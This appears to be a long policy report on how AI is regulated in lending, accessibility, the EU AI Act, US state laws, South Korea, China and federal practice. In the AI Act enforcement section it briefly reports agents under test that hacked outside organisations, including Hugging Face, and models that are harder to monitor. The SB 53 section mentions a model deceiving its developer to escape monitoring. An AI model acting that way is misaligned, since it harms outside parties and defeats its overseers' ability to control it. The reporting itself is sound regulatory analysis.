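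A year earlier, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had stated that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons even if they cannot explain their own models. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The duty to give reasons survives because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But borrowers no longer have a federal enforcer committed to this reading.

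The bureau then changed Regulation B. Since 21 July 2026 the rule has stated that the credit act does not cover disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without good justification. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using the theory and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A model has no intentions, and there is little direct evidence of intent if its developer never told it to consider race. Under the new rule, the claim about college default rates would have to rest on state law or on proof of intent.

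Fair housing groups and two companies that test models for bias have sued to overturn the change. They did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, according to the blog, and the bureau may well win there because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims.

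Bank regulators are still giving the issue some attention. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk that algorithms will refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)).

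### California's rules

California's privacy regulator has gone further than any federal agency. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A company must tell people before it uses the software on them, let them opt out, and explain on request how the software reached its result. It can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. Companies must also assess the risks of these uses, and they have until 31 December 2027 to do so for uses already under way.

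The rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. An early draft also covered software that played a large part in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped this after businesses objected. To count as involved in the decision, a reviewer must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the power to change the result. That definition is better than the undefined "solely" in Article 22, though a company could still satisfy it with a trained reviewer who almost always agrees with the software.

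The lending provisions will matter less than they appear to because California's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what Daniel would put on his loan application. The rules will affect employers and large landlords more. Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on the same day, will require banks to show refused applicants the data the AI used (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk.

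### Do these safeguards change decisions?

The evidence is best for the right to correct data. An FTC study of about 1,000 consumers, published in 2013, found that one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. About one in twenty of the consumers moved into a better risk category as a result. People who never learn which report a lender used cannot get that benefit. But many disputes fail. When the FTC went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded, nearly 70 percent still believed their reports were wrong, and almost half of those planned to stop disputing them.

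There is much less evidence on whether stated reasons help refused applicants. A study could follow people after a refusal and compare those who received tested reasons with those who received the usual codes. A regulator could require lenders to take part.

Explanations do little to help people supervise models. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked understood it better, but they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. The participants were paid online workers with little at stake, so a trained loan officer might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will supervise a transparent model well.

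Human review has a worse record. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. This doesn't prove that the clerks were careless, since the software might have been right, but they were busy and the system gave them little reason to disagree. The researcher Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

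People do not necessarily make fairer decisions when they intervene. Before 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override its models, and Massachusetts alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

A reviewer is more likely to help if the applicant brings something the model lacked. Mary Louis had a voucher and a reason why it mattered, and she needed someone with the authority to take it into account. This kind of appeal costs a company more than having a clerk approve every refusal, but the clerk spends time on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. It works only if the applicant knows roughly what went wrong, which is the best argument for giving accurate reasons. For the wearable's maker, the cheapest version would be a notice with two tested reasons and the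 phone number of someone who can overturn a refusal.

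## Making AI products usable by disabled people

Accessibility laws rarely mention AI, but they require many companies to remove barriers for disabled people. For example, a phone number on a refusal notice is of little use to a deaf applicant, and a blind applicant can read the notice only if it works with a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a Braille display.

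The main European law is the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 EU directive whose duties have applied to listed products and services since 28 June 2025. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) forbids discrimination by state and local governments and by businesses open to the public. A 2010 communications law requires accessible calling, messaging and video meetings. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act sets standards for the technology that federal agencies buy or use.

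| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach a stand-alone chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Computers, phones, payment and ticket machines, e-readers; online shopping, consumer banking, telecoms, e-books, passenger transport, access to television | Sign-up, login and payment, but perhaps not the conversation |
| ADA, private businesses | "Places of public accommodation", such as shops, banks and clinics | Courts disagree |
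| ADA, state and local government | Public bodies' services, including those that contractors run for them | Only if a public body offers it |
| 2010 communications law | Internet calls, messages between people, video meetings, and equipment for them | Probably not |
| Section 508 | Technology that federal agencies buy, build or use | Only the version an agency uses |

### Whether a stand-alone chatbot is covered

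The European directive defines e-commerce as an online service provided at a consumer's request "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". Under ACM's *Accessibility of e-commerce services and electronic communications services*, guidance from the Dutch consumer regulator, this includes subscriptions, digital services and offers provided in exchange for personal data. Signing up for a chatbot, even for a free account, would therefore count as e-commerce.

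The guidance limits the duty to activities related to making the contract, such as searching, choosing, logging in and paying. The directive's preamble also refers to the online *sale* of any product or service. On that reading, a blind customer must be able to buy a chatbot subscription but has no clear right to a chat window that works with her screen reader. A regulator could reply that the directive requires the provider's website and app to be accessible, and that the chat is part of both. *Inclusivity by design*, from the law firm Freshfields, advises examining each service's purpose and function. A chatbot that takes orders during the conversation is much more clearly covered.

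The directive may not cover the wearable assistant itself. It covers complete, multipurpose computers, including smartphones, and equipment that people mainly use for calls and messages. The maker could argue that a clip-on microphone is neither. That argument would not work for a voice assistant built into a phone's operating system, because the directive covers phones and their operating systems.

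The directive may also apply to the maker's instalment plan, because it treats most consumer credit as a banking service. Information for borrowers must then be no harder than level B2, an upper-intermediate standard for language learners, so a refusal notice full of credit-scoring jargon could break the rule. Service providers with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt, including many AI start-ups.

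US courts have disagreed about whether the ADA covers companies with no premises open to the public, such as Netflix and most chatbot companies. In 2012 a federal judge in Massachusetts let deaf customers sue Netflix over missing captions. In 2015 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the ADA did not apply to Netflix, because its service had no connection to a physical place. A supermarket's chatbot is therefore easier to challenge under the ADA than ChatGPT. The Justice Department could clarify the duty, but Palamountain (2026) describes the department's work on a web rule for private businesses as "paused indefinitely".

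The 2010 communications law covers text messages "between individuals", which would not naturally include messages to a machine. Section 508 binds federal agencies rather than their suppliers, but developers that want to sell to those agencies have a reason to meet its standards.

### Checking a chat or voice assistant

Most accessibility checks start from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international technical standard. Level Access' *European Accessibility Act* reports that a revised European standard, published on 2 September 2026, moves from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2.

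Suppose the wearable's maker tests its device and phone app, starting with the app while the screen is off. Chatbots usually display an answer a few words at a time, which a screen reader may ignore or speak in fragments. The app should announce that an answer has arrived and let the user move through it by heading or paragraph. Buttons need names, and the user must be able to stop a long answer without a mouse. If the assistant produces a chart, it must also supply a description.

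The tester then tries the product without sound and without speaking. Spoken answers should appear as text in the app, and any warning tone needs a light or vibration as well. For products it covers, the European directive requires alternatives to voice commands, so users must be able to type. It also requires an alternative to biometric identification. If the wearable unlocks only when it recognises its owner's voice, someone who loses their voice after a stroke cannot unlock it.

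Timing matters especially for voice assistants, because the software has to detect when a person has finished talking. In 2023 Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter and found that speech recognition often cut them off or misunderstood them. They then adjusted a consumer system using recordings from 91 people who stutter. The adjusted system cut speakers off 79 percent less often, and its word error rate fell from 25.4 to 9.9 percent. The wearable could let owners choose how long it waits before responding.

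To test error handling, the tester gives the assistant an ambiguous order. The assistant should explain in plain words what went wrong and read back a purchase before making it. A sighted user might notice a mistaken "twelve tickets" on the screen, but a blind user may depend on the assistant to read it aloud.

A manufacturer whose device falls under the directive must cover accessibility as well as radio security in its technical file and EU declaration of conformity. The instructions must list the assistive devices the manufacturer has tested with the product. A service provider must publish an explanation of how its service meets the rules. In the Netherlands, it need not commission an independent audit, but it must report unresolved serious faults to the regulator within a week and minor ones within a month. In the United States, federal buyers commonly ask suppliers for a conformance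 report, which the supplier usually writes itself.

Automated tools speed up accessibility testing but miss many faults. In 2017 Britain's Government Digital Service built a web page with more than 140 deliberate faults and ran several checkers on it, the best of which found about 40 percent. A checker can detect that an image has no description, but it generally can't tell whether a description is accurate or whether someone can follow a conversation by ear. To find those problems, the maker needs disabled testers who try to complete real tasks.

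### accessiBe's automatic fix

accessiBe sold accessWidget, a plug-in that used AI to adjust a website as people visited it. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the company advertised that the tool "allows every business to meet ADA and WCAG compliance in 48 hours" for $490 a year. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that the tool did not make every customer's site compliant. Fredrikson quotes the complaint's finding that it had failed on basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images.

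The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid-for articles as independent reviews. Disabled users had judged the product poorly, and the accessibility specialist Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, points to tools and guides that had appeared to help people block it.

accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds. At the advertised price that would cover about 2,000 one-year subscriptions. The order became final in April 2025 and bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any site compliant unless it has evidence. It lasts 20 years and requires annual reports, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*.

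The payment does not cover customers' legal bills, which were the larger loss for some. A blind man sued the online glasses shop Eyebobs in 2021 although it used accessiBe's tool, and Eyebobs settled by agreeing to have specialists fix its site. In 2024 a New York dermatology practice sued accessiBe, alleging that the practice had bought the tool to avoid such lawsuits and was sued anyway. UsableNet, which sells competing services, counted more than 1,000 businesses with accessibility widgets among those sued that year, about a quarter of the total. This suggests that buying a widget is a poor defence, though it doesn't prove that widgets attract lawsuits, since many of these sites were probably inaccessible to begin with.

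AI has improved since accessiBe made its claims, and coding agents can now repair a site's code, which a widget does not change. But accessiBe would still need tests on a wide range of sites to claim that such a service works on any website.

### Automatic captions for phone calls

The FCC has closely supervised one AI accessibility product, captioned telephone service, which lets people with hearing loss speak on a call and read what the other person says. A fund that US telecom companies pay into covers the cost, and the FCC decides which providers may draw on it.

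Every captioned call used to involve an assistant, who typically listened to the caller and repeated each word into speech recognition software trained on the assistant's voice. In June 2018 the FCC allowed providers to use speech recognition alone, after a study by the research organisation MITRE. Automatic captions can be quicker and cheaper, and no stranger hears the conversation. Critics objected that MITRE had tested the software in ideal laboratory conditions, according to Speech Technology's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition*.

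The FCC then approved companies one at a time. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) allowed the provider ClearCaptions to receive money while the agency verified that its actual service met the minimum standards. In August 2021 a larger provider, CaptionCall, won conditional approval to use automatic captions when no assistant was available.

Phone captions must be "verbatim", so providers may not intentionally alter what a caller says unless the user asks for a summary. In the CaptionCall order, the FCC applied that standard to software. The rule has become more important with language models, which can easily turn a hesitant answer into a confident one.

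A requirement that captions be verbatim does not specify how many mistakes are too many. In 2020 the FCC proposed a numerical standard based on word error rate, which adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words spoken. If a pharmacist says "do not take the blue tablets with food" and the caption omits "not", the error rate is one in eight, or 12.5 percent. Omitting "the" gives the same rate, although only the missing "not" could hurt someone. A good standard would therefore also count errors that change the meaning, and it would measure how far captions lag behind speech.

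The accuracy of automatic captions varies widely with the speaker and the line. The captioning company Aberdeen, which has an interest in making automatic captions look poor, put their error rate in video meetings at 5 to 10 percent (Aberdeen's *Video Conferencing Caption Quality Addressed in the Latest CVAA Report*). At 150 words a minute, that is roughly 7 to 15 mistakes a minute. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition and found average error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The software has improved considerably since, but those results support the critics' complaint about laboratory tests, because a good average can hide poor service for some callers.

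MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* (2024) found that nobody was measuring captioned phone calls against standards for accuracy or delay, and proposed ways to test both. That October, disability groups asked the FCC to adopt performance measures for all providers and to let users switch to a human captioner whenever they need one. Three leading companies supported giving users that option, according to TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024).

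The consent rules for artificial-voice calls could also catch people who speak through a synthetic voice, whom the FCC proposed in 2024 to exempt.

### Enforcement in Europe

The European Accessibility Act leaves enforcement to national authorities and courts. ACM's *Majority of large online stores are not accessible for customers with disabilities* reports checks on about 100 of the largest Dutch online shops, along with large telecom and energy companies. On 61 percent of the sites, customers could not place an order using assistive technology. Some order buttons did not respond to a keyboard, and some sites blocked users with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The regulator is telling the worst performers what to fix before it considers penalties.

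French disability groups sued four large retailers. In May 2026 a court in Lille dismissed the case against Auchan because its revenue fell below a €250 million threshold in an older French law, though the directive has no such threshold. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, notes that disabled testers had failed Auchan's site on 9 of the 13 sections they assessed. The groups have appealed, and the result will matter to every French company with revenue between €2 million and €250 million.

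On 4 June 2026, a court in Caen gave Carrefour six months, until December, to make its website and app accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day it is late. Carrefour had argued that it met about 71 percent of France's accessibility criteria, but the court held that it had to meet all the criteria that applied (Silktide, 2026). A full year's delay would cost only €182,500, so the order itself probably puts more pressure on a large supermarket chain than the penalty does.

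France's consumer authority has begun its own inspections and expects its first results in early 2027 (Deboisière, 2026, *Accessibilité numérique*). Davis (2026) observes in *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* that there have been fewer large penalties than commentators predicted.

### Deadlines for US public bodies

In 2024 the Justice Department required state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1. The rule includes content that contractors provide, so it covers a city's chatbot even if an AI company runs it. Four days before the first deadline, the department postponed it. Governments serving 50,000 or more people now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028 (DOJ, 2026).

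The ADA's general ban on discrimination applies in the meantime. Organizations that receive federal health funding have separate deadlines of May 2026 or May 2027, depending on their number of employees. Those deadlines were unchanged in April, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*.

### Whether this counts as AI oversight

Accessibility regulators have an advantage over most others because they can test a product from outside. A privacy authority may need a company's internal records to learn how it trained a model, but anyone with a screen reader can check whether a chat window works with it. The FCC had further power over the captioning programme, because it decided whether software could replace a human assistant and could stop paying if the service fell short.

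Accessibility rules may do little to make AI products usable by disabled people, because most of the duties cover the interface and not the model's answers. European enforcement has focused on shops and utilities, and the FTC's order against accessiBe restricted the company's advertising but did not require it to improve its tool.

The distinction does not hold when the AI's answer is itself the accessibility feature. A blind owner who asks the wearable to read a medicine label cannot check the answer against the box, so an inaccurate reading is as much a barrier as a missing one. WCAG requires an image's text alternative to serve the same purpose as the image. A regulator that applied this requirement to AI-written descriptions would have to measure how often they are wrong.

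## What laws written for AI have added

Few older rules let anyone test a model before people rely on it, and legislators wrote the AI-specific laws partly to fill that gap. The most ambitious is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. The Act would therefore still apply to the wearable's American maker if it closed its Dublin office.

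### The AI Act's new timetable

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models (ones that can perform many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT).

The EU changed the dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI half of the Digital Omnibus. It appeared in the Official Journal nine days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The other half of the Omnibus, on the GDPR, is still a proposal.

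| Part of the AI Act | Date | Maximum fine (share of worldwide turnover) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people they are talking to AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
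| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, moved from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, moved from August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The limit for large companies is the higher of the two figures. A company with a turnover of €3 billion could pay up to €210 million for a banned practice and €90 million for most other breaches, compared with €120 million under the GDPR. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) notes that smaller businesses face the lower one. If the wearable's maker had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum for a banned practice would be €1.4 million.

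Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Act's newest ban, now three days old, covers "nudifier" apps and general tools that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban would probably have covered Grok's editing of women's photographs in January. At the time, the Commission had to use the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

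Under the disclosure duty, when the wearable phones a dentist in Milan, the dentist must be told that the caller is an AI. The FCC proposed the same rule for American calls in 2024 but never adopted it. The device's synthetic speech must also carry a machine-readable mark. Products already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to add one.

The high-risk rules, which cover the model that decides which buyers may pay in instalments, would add much more. The maker would have to document how it trained and tested the model, keep logs, design the model so that a person can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. After any substantial change, the maker would have to assess the model again, whereas it can replace the wearable's cloud model without telling the FCC.

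Orrick explains that a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 falls under these rules only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. The wearable's maker could launch its credit model in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it made no major changes. This rewards companies for launching early and leaving old models unchanged. The delay itself is easier to defend, because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready.

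### The AI Office's first cases

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists duties for every provider, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

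These providers must report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code that most large developers have signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model taken off the market. Until August 2026, it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered access to a new model while Anthropic proved more difficult. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, "if needed", once the new powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

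The Office has used only its power to ask questions so far.

- **24 August 2026:** The Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recounts. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The most advanced developers had to answer questions about model security, outside testers' access and monitoring after release.
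- **October:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both had volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
- **November:** The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

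By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or an order to change a model. A company that ignores a simple request receives a second one and can then be fined, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv also reports that many developers had published only sketchy training-data summaries, or none, although the duty to publish them was a year old.

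The Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter to EU leaders, several safety groups and two members of the European Parliament complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask for staff who can check claims about computing power and test results.

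The OpenAI and Anthropic cases also raise the question of whether the Act covers laboratory tests. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The agents in both cases were being tested, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act. The Commission has two good replies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers has plainly reached the real world. The duty to assess large-scale risks also expressly includes risks from a model's development. The companies could answer that they never intended a real-world test, and that a model nobody can buy is not yet on the market. If the companies are right, the Act's coverage will be weakest before release, when developers know least about a new model.

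Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act's reporting duty, so the complaint may be about how late the notice came.

### Data protection authorities and the AI Act

The AI Office also supervises products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise the rest. If the wearable's maker licensed its model from another company, a national regulator would be responsible and could order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall the product.

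Many countries were slow to appoint these authorities. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

Some countries have given their data protection authorities a role in enforcing the AI Act. IDPC's *Artificial Intelligence*, from Malta's authority, explains that the Act assigns such regulators high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts. The EDPB recommended in 2024 that every country give its data protection authority this role (gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024)). In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission has some functions under the Act, but the law giving it supervision and enforcement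 powers is still to come.

The Act leaves the GDPR in force, so in practice a company has to satisfy both. The Act's preamble, quoted by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, confirms that people keep all their existing rights, including those over automated decisions. Malta's regulator goes further, writing that the GDPR "takes legal precedence".

The overlap could make the GDPR easier to enforce. If the wearable's credit model rejects a customer, she can demand an explanation under the GDPR, but she and the regulator may struggle to check it. From December 2027 the maker will need logs and test records for that model, and authorities that protect fundamental rights, including Malta's regulator, will be able to request them. The Omnibus also now lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find out whether a model is biased, with safeguards such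 as access controls and prompt deletion.

Co-operation between the regulators is less settled. When the Omnibus was still a proposal, the EDPB and the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, welcomed a requirement for the AI Office to work with national authorities. They also asked for an observer's seat on the board of member states' AI officials. Without close contact, the DPC and the AI Office could each question X about Grok and reach different conclusions.

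### California, New York and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new model. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

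Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports are confidential, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify. An agent that broke into Hugging Face and hurt nobody might therefore not have required a report.

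The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. California does not appear to have fined anyone yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public, and OpenAI disputed the group's reading of it.

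New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to resemble California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

Both states also regulate companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law took effect two months later. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation of California's law can sue for at least $1,000, so families no longer have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. Neither law requires companies to test whether their safeguards work in long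 conversations.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law, then rewrote it in May 2026 before it took effect, so it has not yet been enforced. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review.

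### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label realistic synthetic media. Operators of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as healthcare and lending, must manage risks and provide human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations have safety duties, though the government said when the law took effect that no existing model met all the criteria. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

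China is the only one of these jurisdictions where a company routinely needs official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. Since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The accompanying standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

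The Chinese tests are stricter than anything in the EU or the United States, but they are mainly designed to keep chatbots from criticising the state, so a high score is weak evidence that a model gives safe medical advice. The regulator also acts after launch, and in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that had not registered or that produced fake nude images.

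### Dangerous capabilities and release decisions

General rules mostly depend on a victim, a transaction or someone's personal data. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen involves none of these until somebody uses it. Babwah Brennen and colleagues say the risk of AI-assisted weapons is "beyond the scope of consumer protection". The FTC could act if a company lied about its safety tests, but it would have little basis to act against a company that ran no tests and promised nothing. The AI Act and SB 53 do apply to that company.

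The other real addition is incident reporting. A duty to report incidents by a deadline closes the gap that the Medicare breach exposed in Australian law, as long as "incident" is defined broadly enough. California's definition may be too narrow.

Apart from China's clearance system, there is little evidence that any of these laws has changed a release. In China, Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after official approval. There is no published record of the EU or California laws delaying or altering a particular model. These laws may have influenced decisions that outsiders cannot see, because developers now have to write a report before release and know that regulators may read it. Many large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, so the frameworks alone are weak evidence of legal pressure.

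### Federal practice in 2026

The clearest case of a Western government taking an advanced model off the market relied on export controls, which are general rules restricting many kinds of sensitive technology. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

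An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the combination amounts to licensing in practice, since a company that has watched a competitor lose two models for 19 days will be reluctant to decline.

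This arrangement passes the most basic test of oversight, because the government did stop a product, but it is much weaker on accountability. A licensing statute would normally set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found a danger, fixed it or just used their leverage. Officials could use the same power against a company for political reasons, and the public would have trouble noticing.

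According to Reuters (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in the White House accord of 29 September to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. The accord contains no penalties, so enforcement would depend largely on the FTC treating a broken promise as deception. Outside auditors could examine systems that no federal agency has a general power to inspect, but their value will depend on whether they can publish what they find.

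### The campaign to override state laws

The administration wants a single national policy on AI and has tried several ways to override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An executive order that December created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. It also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state law, which led to the proposed statement on hidden steering.

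An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs an act of Congress, a court ruling or an agency with the necessary power. The order asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, but the FCC does not appear to have adopted one.

Many lawyers doubt that the FCC could override state AI laws. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, but a chatbot is a service that people reach through a network, much like a shopping website. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up its own power to regulate broadband in that way. Its claim to authority over AI models, which it has never regulated, looks even weaker. Supporters can point to a provision that lets the FCC set aside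 state laws that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services, but a rule about publishing safety frameworks doesn't do that. The FCC has a stronger claim over AI-voiced calls, where it has a statute to apply.

Congress could override state laws, but that has become less likely because Democrats won both chambers in November. They won partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The December order exempted child safety from the national legislation it asked officials to draft, so the companion chatbot laws are probably less likely to be overridden than Colorado's.

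### Whether existing law is enough

In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, argues for relying on existing law. It says nobody yet knows how people will use AI, so detailed rules written now will forbid useful things and miss harmful ones. It adds that laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already apply, and that regulators who wait can write better rules once they have evidence. ICLE wants Congress to block state laws on how companies design and train models, but to leave states free to enforce their general consumer laws.

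ACT | The App Association, an industry group, supports a similar conclusion with a list of federal statutes and agencies that already cover AI uses. The list is accurate and useful, and the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Workado show that existing law can deal with false claims about AI without new wording. But the list doesn't show whether anyone enforces these laws.

ICLE's main evidence on cost is a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that differing state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate assumes that every state has its own privacy law, and it does not cover AI laws. The worry about conflicting definitions is justified, because an employer hiring in New York City, Colorado and California has to follow three sets of rules. New York's decision to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's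 law suggests that states can reduce the problem themselves.

ICLE also wants regulators to loosen existing rules that assume a human pilot, driver or loan officer. General Motors asked in January 2018 for permission to sell a car built for self-driving, and the regulator took 15 months to seek public comment. GM withdrew the request in 2020. The example supports modernising old rules, but it weakens the claim that technology-neutral law is enough. ICLE's objection to the rule that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit also weakens that claim. That rule is one of the few general rules that make a lender examine what its model did.

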